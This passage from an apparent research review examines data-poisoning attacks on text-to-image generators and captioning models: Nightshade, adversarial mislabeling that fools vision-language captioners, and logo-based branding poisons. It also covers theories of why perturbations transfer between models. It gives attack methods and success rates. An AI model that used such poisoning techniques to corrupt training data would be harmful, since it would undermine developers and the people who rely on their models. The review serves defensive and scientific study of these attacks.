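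They call the difficulty of this task alignment difficulty. For $N$ pairs of an image $x_i$ and a text $y_i$, it is:

$$A=\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{i}D(x_i,y_i)+\frac{1-\gamma}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\big|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k)-D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\big|$$

The first term is the average distance between a picture and its caption. The second is large when similar pictures have dissimilar captions, or the reverse. All distances run from 0 to 1, and the researchers set the weight $\gamma$ to 0.8.

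Poisoning one concept barely changes the alignment difficulty, $A$, which was about 0.44 for clean data. If 200 of 20,000 pairs are poisoned, the first term of $A$ can rise by at most $0.8\times 0.01=0.008$, and the change in the second is negligible. The theory predicts that a model will learn one wrong link about as easily as a correct one, without affecting other words. Poisoning more concepts raises $A$, until the model can no longer learn the contradictory matches and starts to average them. In the experiments, mislabelling 500 concepts raised $A$ to 0.59, and only 36 per cent of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures then matched their prompts.

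The theory doesn't depend on the details of cross-attention, so it should also apply to a diffusion transformer that processes text and image as one sequence, but Ding and colleagues did not test one. They also say they can't predict the value of $A$ at which a given model will collapse, because it depends on the architecture. With the same mislabelled data and the same $A$, 36 per cent of pictures matched their prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 47 per cent on SDXL and 72 per cent on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

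The theory has a more basic limitation for questions of transfer, which is that it assigns the same difficulty to a victim model whether or not the poison misleads that model's encoder. Ding and colleagues compute the distances with CLIP, whichever generator they are studying, and Nightshade's perturbations have little effect on models like CLIP. An altered dog photograph captioned "dog" is therefore a nearly normal pair by CLIP's measure.

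Their results suggest that this matters. Nightshade images for 500 concepts had an $A$ of 0.465, slightly below the 0.470 for 100 mislabelled concepts, but they did more damage. After the Nightshade attacks, 57 per cent of pictures matched their prompts, compared with 65 per cent after the mislabelling. Measuring with CLIP probably understated how wrong the Nightshade pairs were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model they were made for.

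### The noise levels at which poison acts

A perturbation matters more at some noise levels than at others. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* Textual inversion learns only one new word, so its training is easy to trace.

They found that the new word learns mostly at the low and middle noise levels, roughly steps 0 to 600 out of 1,000. At the noisiest steps, the network can predict the noise almost by copying its input, so the word adds little. At the cleanest steps, the input contains almost no trace of the noise, so the network's best prediction is close to zero whatever the word means. Perturbations that increase the noise-prediction loss concentrate at the same low and middle levels, because the attacker computes them from that loss. With clean pictures, the word came to represent the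 object, but with altered ones it learned as much from the background as from the object.

If poison acts mainly at certain noise levels, training only at the others should avoid it. The researchers tried training only from step 600 upward, training only on the part of the picture that shows the object, compressing the pictures as JPEG files first, and combining all three but starting from step 500. The table shows how closely pictures generated after training resembled the original object (higher is better).

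| Training pictures | Normal training | Noisier steps only | Object only | JPEG first | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| AdvDM | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| AdvDM reversed, to lower the loss | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Attack on the encoder | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Average of six perturbations | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

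Avoiding the less noisy steps during training helped a lot against AdvDM, which increases the noise-prediction loss. It barely helped against the attack on the encoder, and it made results worse for the reversed version of AdvDM. The average across all six perturbations hardly changed. The claim that poison acts at low and middle noise levels therefore holds mainly for attacks like AdvDM.

Nightshade is closer to the attack on the encoder. It changes the latent before the training program adds noise, so its effect could be present at every step. Styborski and colleagues did not test Nightshade or train a base model, but their results suggest another reason transfer could fail. Stable Diffusion 3 and other flow-matching models weight the noise levels differently during training. A perturbation computed from the noise-prediction loss could therefore have less effect on such a model, even if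 the model's features matched the surrogate's exactly.

### Captions written by a model

Many developers no longer train on the captions they find online. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 generators. OpenAI described using a vision-language model to write captions for DALL-E 3 in 2023, and every developer in the survey that documented its training data has since done the same. This defeats ordinary mislabelled poison. If an attacker captions a picture of a cat as a dog, the captioning model recognises the cat and replaces the false caption.

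Nightshade still works when the training images are given new captions. When Shan and colleagues replaced every caption with one written by BLIP, a captioning model, the new captions for the altered photographs usually still named the attacked concept or something related to it. The attack success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points.

Nightshade survives here because its perturbations do *not* transfer to the captioning model. Suppose an attacker has altered a dog photograph to resemble a cat. What the generator learns depends on how two separate networks respond:

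| | Caption says "dog" | Caption says "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| **Latent resembles a dog** | A correct pair, so no harm | The word "cat" becomes linked to dogs |
| **Latent resembles a cat** | The word "dog" becomes linked to cats, as Nightshade intends | A consistent pair, so little harm |

If all image models shared one feature space, the perturbation would mislead both the captioning model and the generator. The altered photograph would then be captioned as a cat and serve as an ordinary training example of one. Nightshade's success with machine-written captions is evidence against a feature space shared by all image models, though generators could still share one among themselves.

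Wu and colleagues alter a photograph so that the captioning model misdescribes it, while the generator still receives a picture of what the photograph really shows. The attack therefore doesn't need to mislead the generator's encoder. They fine-tuned three pretrained generators on 12,500 image-caption pairs, with 125 poison images for each of 25 concepts. The attack succeeded 95 per cent of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94 per cent on SDXL and 99 per cent on FLUX. Unaltered pictures with false captions succeeded 85, 93 and 100 per cent of the time on the same models.

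FLUX is a diffusion transformer, so these results provide some of the evidence that the cross-attention theory lacked. They show that a transformer can learn wrong links from a modest number of pictures. If Nightshade fails on a transformer, the reason is probably not that the network can't learn such links, and the encoder is a more likely cause.

The results with mislabelled pictures also show how much dilution matters. Wu and colleagues reached 85 per cent on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 125 mislabelled pictures per concept, mixed with about 9,400 clean pairs. Shan and colleagues needed 750 to reach the same rate on pretrained models, but they mixed theirs with 50,000 or 100,000 clean pairs. The two studies differ in other ways too, but transfer can't account for the gap because neither study's mislabelled pictures had to mislead an encoder.

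A perturbation computed on one captioning model misled others less than 1 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues then computed perturbations on eight open image encoders at once, a strategy that had also improved transfer between classifiers. The table shows how often the captioning model gave the false description.

| Captioning model | Attacker had access to it | Attacker did not use it |
|---|---|---|
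| LLaVA | 89% | 73% |
| BLIP-3 | 93% | 81% |
| CogVLM | 91% | 19% |
| Microsoft Azure | – | 42% |
| Google Vertex | – | 45% |

The second column somewhat overstates how well the attack works, because it covers only the four concept pairs on which the original attack had worked best. Even so, most of the perturbations failed against CogVLM. Wu and colleagues suggest that its image encoder was trained differently from the eight surrogates. Perturbations thus transferred well between some image encoders and badly to another, even though all were vision transformers.

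The attack succeeded on Stable Diffusion 2.1 82 per cent of the time with captions from Microsoft's commercial service and 73 per cent with captions from Google's. The researchers tested only pictures that the service had already misdescribed. An attacker who doesn't know which captioning model a company uses can't select pictures this way, and many of the attacker's pictures would receive correct captions.

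Wu and colleagues also write that feature-space poison computed for one generator is "likely to have low impact on other models". Four of the paper's six authors had worked on Nightshade, which reported success rates of at least 72 per cent in that situation. The remark doesn't refute those earlier results, because Wu and colleagues offer no new experiment to explain the change and the remark helps to justify their own attack. It does suggest that the laboratory no longer thinks attackers can rely on transfer between generators.

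### Poison that needs no shared features

Some poison works on different models because it is content visible in the training pictures. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) blended small logos into training pictures, for example on a bag or a wall, and left the captions unchanged. They did not optimise the pictures against any model. Generators trained on these pictures added the logo to new ones, even when the prompt didn't mention it.

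When every training picture contained a logo, the logo appeared in 28 per cent of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 45 per cent of those from SDXL and 24 per cent of those from FLUX. With a training set of tarot cards, the figures were 45, 40 and 34 per cent. The attack worked on two U-Nets and a transformer without misleading any encoder, so success on several architectures is not in itself evidence that they share a weakness. SDXL's rate was almost twice FLUX's on the first set, and the order of the models changed with the training pictures. Jang and colleagues warn against comparing the models directly, because their resolutions and architectures differ. The same caution applies to Nightshade, where a gap of 10 or 15 points between two victim models could have causes unrelated to their features.

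Dilution also weakened this attack. On SDXL, reducing the share of pictures with logos from 100 to 25 per cent cut the logo's appearance rate from 45 to 10.5 per cent.

The logos were also fairly inconspicuous. The altered pictures differed from the originals by an average LPIPS distance of about 0.1, not far above Nightshade's limit of 0.07. Changes of roughly that size can evidently contain content that a model can learn. This makes it more plausible that faint traces of the destination concept contribute to Nightshade's success on DeepFloyd, although those traces would be spread across the picture rather than concentrated in a small area like a logo.

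### Detection and regular patterns

Developers can also remove poison before training starts, by filtering out the poisoned pictures or cleaning them with a second generator. In Shan and colleagues' tests, general-purpose filters missed most of Nightshade's poison. Removing the pictures with the highest training loss caught 47 per cent of it, and searching for unusual gradients caught less than 32 per cent, each with a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. LightShed, a tool built for this kind of poison, detected almost all of the pictures Nightshade had altered and could remove the alterations.

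Such accuracy implies that Nightshade's perturbations have regular patterns that a detector can learn. These patterns may reflect features that all generators share, but they could also come from the attacker's method. Styborski and colleagues found that the pixel changes made by AdvDM cluster near the largest increase and the largest decrease that the perturbation budget allows. They attribute this to the attack's calculation, which keeps enlarging any change that helps until it reaches the limit. The same clustering would appear with almost any network. Nightshade limits LPIPS instead of individual pixel changes, so its patterns may look different, but they could also result from how the attack is calculated.

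Training a detector on poison from one surrogate and testing it on poison from another, whose encoder was trained separately, would show whether the patterns depend on the surrogate. Even if the detector recognised both, the two sets of perturbations might only have the same texture, and how similar two perturbations look does not determine whether they move a given encoder's latents in the same direction. Computing the measure $q$ on the second encoder would show whether the first set of perturbations moves that encoder's latents toward the destination concept.

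## Whether separately trained image generators learn the same features

Researchers can also test the shared feature space claim without poisoning, by comparing how separately trained models respond to the same noise or the same pictures. Several such comparisons have found strong similarities, but most used small diffusion models or models that recognise images, and the definition of "the same features" varies from study to study.

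### Four meanings of "the same features"

Suppose one model describes every picture by two numbers, $u$ and $v$. A second model uses $u+v$ and $u-v$ instead. Neither of its numbers corresponds to $u$ or $v$ alone, but simple arithmetic converts one description into the other, and all distances between pictures grow by the same factor. A third model uses $u$ and $10v$. Each of its numbers corresponds to one of the first model's, but pictures that differ only in $v$ are ten times as far apart. If the later layers of each model compensate for these differences, all three could still generate identical pictures.

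| Possible meaning | What a tester compares | What agreement would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The same output for the same noise | Finished pictures | Whether the networks have similar features inside |
| The same geometry | Distances between pictures' features | Whether any single feature has a counterpart |
| A simple linear map | One model's features and a prediction of them from the other's | Whether the distances match |
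| The same units | The responses of individual units | What the unmatched units represent |

Claims about attacks rarely specify what learning "the same features" means. Shan and colleagues' "generalizable image features" could fit several meanings, and so could the "generative consensus" that Qiu and colleagues proposed.

### The same picture from the same noise

With a deterministic sampler, which adds no randomness during generation, a diffusion model's picture depends only on the model and the starting noise. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, gave different models the same noise and compared the results using SSCD, a network that detects copied images. Their reproducibility score is the share of picture pairs with an SSCD similarity above 0.6:

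$$\mathrm{RP}=\mathbb{P}\big(\mathrm{SSCD}(x_1,x_2)>0.6\big)$$

The estimate used 10,000 noise samples. The main comparison covered seven models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with a training set of 50,000. The models included U-Nets and a transformer, and they differed in their training and sampling methods. Even the least similar pair scored 0.7. Another model, trained only on 50,000 pictures generated by an existing model, scored 0.80 against that model.

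The agreement was weaker when the models had to fill in a missing part of a picture. Models of the same type, whether U-Nets or transformers, still produced similar results, but scores between the two types fell below 0.3 for one test picture. This task uses the denoising network's gradients as well as its output, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gradients may differ between architectures even when the outputs are similar. Attackers also compute perturbations from gradients, so similar outputs may be poor evidence that two models have the same weaknesses.

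Zhang and colleagues found that GANs and variational autoencoders (VAEs) did not reproduce each other's pictures from the same noise. Latent diffusion models typically use VAEs as encoders, so the finding about denoising networks may not extend to encoders. But the study tested how VAEs decode noise, not whether they encode the same picture alike.

### Networks trained on separate pictures

All seven models in the main comparison had learned from the same photographs. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, instead trained pairs of U-Nets that had the same design but shared no training pictures. They used faces from CelebA and varied the size of each training set from 1 picture to 100,000, then generated faces from both networks using the same noise.

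When trained on up to 100 pictures, each network reproduced faces from its own training set. With 1,000, the faces still resembled training pictures but were sometimes distorted. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the pictures in either training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned nearly the same denoising function.

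The amount of data needed depends on the pictures and the network. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model from scratch on CIFAR-10, 16,384 pictures were not enough for it to learn the collection properly. A model first trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories, nearly managed it with 4,096. Faces are much more alike than a text-to-image generator's training pictures, so 100,000 is not a general threshold.

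Part of the agreement comes from the networks' design. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their denoisers separate image from noise using wave-like patterns that follow edges and fill smooth areas. The networks used these patterns even on artificial images where other patterns would have worked better. Networks with the same built-in biases can learn the same function more easily than networks with different ones.

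*The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) reports that when samplers injected fresh noise during generation, the networks produced similar pictures only if the injected noise was the same. In tests with a small U-Net trained on 100,000 CelebA faces, the pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the same injected noise and 0.02 with different injected noise. The starting noise hardly mattered, since with the same injected noise, the similarity was 0.93 for the same starting noise and 0.89 for different starting noise. Tests of whether networks agree must therefore control all the noise when they use this kind of sampler.

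Separately trained generators are also less alike in fine detail. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compared two U-Nets trained on separate sets of 100,000 CelebA faces by having them denoise the same pictures. The networks shared the overall structure of the denoising function but diverged when the pictures contained little noise, which is when a denoiser has to determine small details.

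### How much simple statistics explain

In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 face images, all 32 by 32 pixels. All four networks generated similar faces from the same noise, so the agreement doesn't require a common architecture, at least for small images of faces.

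A much simpler model predicted many of these results. It uses only the average training picture and the covariance, which records how pixel values vary together. The covariance defines a set of patterns, for example overall brightness or light from one side. If the starting noise contains an amount $a_k$ of pattern $k$, measured from the average picture, the finished picture contains:

$$b_k=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\sigma^2}}\;a_k$$

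Here $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the pattern among the training pictures, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the starting noise. When the noise is strong, a pattern with a variance of 9 comes out about three times as strong as one with a variance of 1. Two large random samples from the same collection have almost the same average and covariance, so the simple model turns the same starting noise into almost the same picture whichever sample it is fitted to.

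This model has no concept of an eye or a dog. Much of the agreement between diffusion models could therefore come from common statistics of colour and layout, even if the networks represent concepts differently. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that when they gave one model the same noise but different category labels, some of the pictures had similar colours and structure but showed different things.

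Wang and colleagues found that faces closer to the simple model's predictions were also more consistent between the two training sets, but the correlation was only 0.24, so the model leaves much unexplained.

Networks agreed much less when their training sets were deliberately chosen to differ in mean or variance than when the sets were random halves of one collection. Two companies' training collections could easily differ more than random halves do, so the experiments with random halves are a favourable case for agreement.

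### Measuring neighbours and distances

To compare features directly, a tester passes the same pictures through two models. One common measure, mutual nearest neighbours, is the average overlap between the models' lists of each picture's closest neighbours. Let $S_A(i)$ be the $k$ pictures whose features are closest to those of picture $i$ in model A, and $S_B(i)$ the same for model B. For $n$ pictures, the score is:

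$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means that the neighbours are identical. Two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average.

Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of pictures at once. It also runs from 0 to 1. If each picture has one feature, the linear version of CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' values.

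Suppose that three models give five pictures these invented values:

| Picture | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Cat | 4 | 100 | 10 |
| Tiger | 6 | 104 | 33 |
| Toaster | 20 | 110 | 100 |

With $k=1$, every picture has the same nearest neighbour in models A and B. The dog and the wolf are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the cat and the tiger, and the toaster's nearest neighbour is the tiger. The models' neighbour score is 1, but their CKA is only 0.48, because model A puts the toaster far from all the animals and model B puts it next to the tiger.

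Models A and C give the same neighbour only for the toaster, so their score is 0.2, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. Their CKA is 0.90, because both put the toaster far from everything else and CKA weights large distances heavily. The two measures therefore rank models B and C in opposite orders, so a claim that two models have "similar representations" should specify the measure.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

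*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known general argument for shared features. It proposes that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge toward a common statistical model of the world. It gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend to learn simple solutions.

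Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by finding each model's 10 nearest neighbours for each of 1,000 photographs. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks had more neighbours in common. The researchers also gave language models the captions of pictures given to vision models, and better language models were more similar to the vision models. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, about 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this indicates strong or poor alignment.

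None of the 78 vision models is an image generator. Sixty are convolutional networks trained to recognise pictures or tell them apart, one is a convolutional network with random weights, and 17 are vision transformers. The hypothesis also covers only systems that have to do many tasks well, and Huh and colleagues accept that special-purpose systems might not converge. A generator's autoencoder has only one task, while its denoising network has to deal with thousands of concepts. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect convergence in the denoising network than in the encoder, where Nightshade's perturbations appear to act.

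*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), the main critique, argues that larger models can score higher without being more similar, for two reasons. First, larger models have more features, which raises the CKA expected by chance. If two models each have $d$ random, unrelated features and are tested on $n$ pictures, their linear CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$, or about 0.5 for 1,024 features and 1,024 pictures. Second, larger models have more layers, and researchers often report only the best match between any two layers. Comparing two 12-layer models gives 144 chances to find a high score, and comparing two 24-layer models gives 576.

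Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pictures, so that picture 1 in one model was compared with, say, picture 630 in the other. They repeated this many times, took a high value $\tau$ from the shuffled scores and rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

The correction turns a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 into 0.2. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, proposed from these results, is that capable models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are.

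*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason to distrust raw CKA. Language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, while trained ones averaged only 0.612. A high score can therefore come from similar architectures before the models have learned anything.

Supporters of the original hypothesis have a partial reply, because *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the correction can remove the CKA trend through the way it handles the best match over many layers. The loss of the trend therefore leaves open whether distances converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

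The claim that has held up best in these debates is that separately trained models agree on which inputs are nearest neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it also notes that the measures are inconsistent with each other. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits a much weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Applying even this weaker claim to image generators means extrapolating from other kinds of model.

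### Translating one latent space into another

To check whether two encoders store the same information in different channels, a tester can look for a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ that predict one encoder's latents from the other's:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert W E_1(x_i)+b-E_2(x_i)\rVert_2^2$$

*Comparing the latent space of generative models* (2022) translated latents from one model to another, using VAEs and a GAN. An error in the latent is hard to interpret, so the researchers also decoded the translated latents with the second model and measured how far the resulting pictures were from the originals. They compared this error with the first model's reconstruction error, which shows how much detail was missing before translation.

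*Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) reports the experiment closest to the question about encoders. The researchers trained the same image autoencoder more than once and used 1,000 pictures to fit a translation between two of the latent spaces. They then encoded pictures with one copy, translated the latents and decoded them with the other. Every type of translation they tried gave satisfactory results, including one that could only rotate or reflect the latent space. But they concluded that rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances, do not fully describe how the spaces are related. So separate training runs of one autoencoder can produce latents that are easy to translate but have somewhat different geometry.

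Linear translation is weaker evidence of shared features when the latents are large. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2024) fitted linear maps between five kinds of generative model, including a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, using 9,000 pictures of faces for each map. If a latent contains more than 9,000 numbers, a linear map can usually fit that many pictures perfectly even when the two spaces are unrelated. To guard against this, the researchers penalised large weights in the maps from the diffusion model and one other model, and also measured the error on new pictures.

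### Matching single units

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for individual units that respond alike in different models. The study covered three GANs and five models that learn features from images, such as CLIP. The researchers generated 1,600 pictures with a GAN and recorded where in each picture every unit responded. They correlated the responses of the GAN's units with those of units in another model. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five best matches, and then looked for GAN units that had a match in all the other models.

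About 50 shared concepts typically emerged for each set of pictures. Some were object parts, and others were simpler properties such as contours or the colour red. When the researchers adjusted a GAN's input to weaken a matched unit, the corresponding object, such as the beer in a glass, could disappear from the picture.

These networks each have thousands of units, so fifty concepts are a small part of what they represent. The method also finds some false matches. Units for a dog's tongue responded where the tongue would normally be, even in a picture where it wasn't visible. The researchers could match a GAN only with a recognition model, because they had no straightforward way to make two GANs generate the same picture.

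The method failed on diffusion models. The researchers suggested that the noisy picture itself largely determines the result of each step, so individual units only refine it. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) later found matching units in diffusion transformers and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, at five model sizes, so the earlier failure did not reflect a fundamental obstacle. But these matches are between a generator and a recognition model, and two generators could each match different OpenCLIP units.

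### Tests on text-to-image generators

In their one small test of text-to-image generators, Zhang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 to 1.4 the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse" and the same 1,000 noise samples. They lowered the similarity threshold from 0.6 to 0.4, which makes a match easier. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 had a reproducibility score of 0.63. The scores between pairs of versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 were below 0.21.

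These models are closely related. The developers trained version 1.2 from version 1.1, then trained both 1.3 and 1.4 from 1.2, using the same data for the last two. Zhang and colleagues see the lower scores as consistent with the split-dataset experiment, but this reading is generous, because at least 79 per cent of the pairs failed an easier test. The score may understate the similarity, since some pictures from versions 1.3 and 1.4 were mirror images of each other. The comparison also used only one prompt, which is too little to generalise from.

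The same test would mean little for latent models with separately trained encoders. These models start from noise in latent space, where the same numbers can stand for different colours and shapes in each model. Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL could therefore generate different images from the same noise even if their denoising networks represented concepts similarly. Stable Diffusion 3 can't start from the same noise as either of them because its latents have a different number of channels.

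| Meaning | Models in the main studies | Comparisons between text-to-image generators |
|---|---|---|
| The same output for the same noise | Diffusion models trained on small photographs or faces | Four related versions of Stable Diffusion, with one prompt |
| The same geometry | Vision models that don't generate pictures, and language models | None |
| A simple linear map | Autoencoders, GANs and small diffusion models | None |
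| The same units | GANs or diffusion transformers, each matched with recognition models | None |

Some of the missing comparisons would be easy to run, because the encoders of Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL are public and both produce four latent channels. A linear map from one encoder's latents to the other's, applied at each grid position, needs only 16 weights and 4 offsets. One 512 by 512 pixel photograph provides 4,096 positions to fit it on, so a few hundred varied photographs should be plenty. A tester could also measure how many nearest neighbours the two encoders have in common.

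Two encoders could score high just because both preserve colours and layout, which could be enough for them to agree on most neighbours. As a baseline, the tester should also find each photograph's neighbours by comparing shrunken copies of the photographs, without an encoder. If those neighbours match each encoder's as well as the encoders match each other, the high score is no evidence that the encoders learned anything in common beyond preserving colours and layout.

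## Whether similar features explain transfer

A poison computed on one encoder could fail on another even if both represent thousands of ordinary photographs in the same way. Similarity tests use such photographs, whereas an attacker searches for unusual pictures that one encoder handles badly. Successful transfer does not show that two models are similar either, because a poison can transfer between models that have little in common except one weakness.

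### Agreement on ordinary pictures

Suppose pictures consist of only two neighbouring colour values, $p_1$ and $p_2$. In photographs, neighbouring values are often almost equal, so let them be exactly equal in every ordinary picture. Three invented encoders each compute one feature from the average of the two values, $m$, and their difference, $d=p_1-p_2$:

$$F_A=m+10d\qquad F_B=m-10d\qquad F_C=m+2d$$

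In ordinary pictures $d$ is 0, so all three encoders return $m$, and any similarity measure will give them a perfect score. Now an attacker with a budget of 2 computes a poison on encoder A:

| Picture | Colour values | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 100, 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary cat | 140, 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Altered dog | 102, 98 | 140 | 60 | 108 |
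| Share of the intended shift, $q$ | | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

Encoder A gives the altered dog image exactly the same features as the cat image. On encoder B, the alteration moves the dog's features away from the cat's, and on encoder C it moves them only a fifth of the way toward the cat's. Comparing the encoders on ordinary pictures could not have revealed this difference, because those pictures don't contain the attacker's pattern.

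Real photographs contain edges and texture, so comparing encoders on them would reveal some of the disagreement. But the same thing can happen with real encoders. Lee and colleagues' robust encoder gives clean photographs nearly the same latents as the original encoder does, yet Nightshade's success rate stayed low on the generator that used the robust encoder.

### Aligned gradients

Demontis and colleagues worked out which properties of two models matter when the alteration is small. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the gradient, which lists how strongly each colour value affects a model's loss. Let $\hat g$ be the surrogate's gradient and $g$ the victim's. If the attacker limits the overall size of the perturbation to $\varepsilon$, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, the best choice is approximately $\delta=\varepsilon\,\hat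 g/\lVert\hat g\rVert$. The victim's loss then rises by about:

$$\Delta\ell\approx\delta\cdot g=\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Transfer therefore depends on the victim's sensitivity, $\lVert g\rVert$, as well as on how well the gradients align, $\cos\theta$. In the invented example, which uses the feature in place of the loss, encoder B is as sensitive as A but has an alignment of −0.995. Encoder C has an alignment of 0.98 but is only a fifth as sensitive as A, so a tester who looked only at alignment would overestimate the poison's effect on C.

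The third factor is how much the surrogate's loss would change if somebody retrained it on a different sample of the same data. If it varies a lot, the attacker may exploit a quirk of one training run. In tests on finished classifiers, Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates usually transferred better. (Regularisation penalises a model for fitting its training data in complicated ways.)

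For poisoning, they replace the loss on the altered picture with the loss on clean pictures after training. The poison $x$ can affect this loss only through the weights $w$ that the victim learns:

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{clean}}=\left(\frac{\partial w}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_w L_{\text{clean}}$$

The same product of sensitivity and alignment then applies, but different surrogates worked best. In poisoning tests on handwritten digits, the best surrogates were generally regularised about as much as the victim, and good alignment mattered more than a stable loss. Some poisons computed on a surrogate did more damage than poison computed on the victim itself, perhaps because the surrogate's smoother loss made a strong poison easier to find.

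These experiments used a few hundred training pictures and simple classifiers such as logistic regression. The poison was meant to raise the overall error rate, and neural networks were only attacked, not used to make the poison. The advice to match regularisation may not carry over to Nightshade, which does not calculate how the poison will change the victim's weights.

The product formula also applies to Nightshade's encoder step, with the distance between the altered photograph's features and the anchor image's features as the loss. Anyone could measure the alignment and sensitivity with the public encoders of Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, without training anything. But the formula holds only for small changes, and Nightshade refines each picture over 500 steps, so $q$ better indicates where the picture's features end up.

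### Shared weaknesses and shared data

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many independent ways there are to fool a classifier. Suppose an alteration needs to have only a share $\alpha$ of the effect it would have if it followed the gradient exactly. For a picture with $D$ colour values, the number of mutually perpendicular directions that achieve this is at most:

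$$k=\min\left(\left\lfloor\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\right\rfloor,\,D\right)$$

If a tenth of the effect is enough to fool a model, there can be 100 directions that fool it. In a test with two fully connected networks that read handwritten digits, an average of 44 directions fooled the surrogate, and 25 of those also fooled the victim. With two convolutional networks, 15 directions fooled the surrogate, and only 2 of those fooled the victim. A standard attack still transferred between the convolutional networks 68 per cent of the time. An attacker needs only one shared direction, so attacks can transfer often even when the models share few directions.

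A large enough perturbation can also mask differences between models. In one test, a perturbation of 1.64 on average crossed the surrogate's decision boundary, and the victim's boundary was on average another 0.63 away. The attack used a perturbation of 5, far more than it needed to cross both. Nightshade used 200 poison images per concept, which may similarly have masked differences between generators.

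Tramèr and colleagues also made transferable perturbations without a surrogate model. To make classifiers confuse 3s and 7s, they shifted each 3 in the direction from the average 3 to the average 7, and each 7 in the opposite direction. Accuracy fell from 98 to 39 per cent for a linear model, from 99 to 43 per cent for a fully connected network and from almost 100 to 76 per cent for a convolutional one. People could still read the digits, although some showed a faint trace of the other digit.

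This matters because Nightshade's images may contain faint traces of the destination concept, such as cats. Those traces could affect separately trained generators just because the photographs of cats in everyone's training data share the same features. Such transfer would be evidence about photographs of cats, and only weak evidence about what happens inside the generators.

Training two models on the same data for the same task doesn't guarantee transfer either. The researchers added a signal to two central pixels, which had opposite signs in every picture of a 3 and the same sign in every picture of a 7. A linear model can't use this signal because neither pixel is informative alone. A quadratic model, which can multiply pixels together, relied on it. Before the change, perturbations had transferred between the two models more than 60 per cent of the time. Afterwards each model was still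 easy to fool, but perturbations that fooled one didn't fool the other.

### Predictive but fragile features

An influential explanation of transfer is that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define these for a task with two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$. A feature $f$ is useful if it is correlated with the correct label, and robustly useful if it stays correlated after the worst alteration that the budget allows:

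$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

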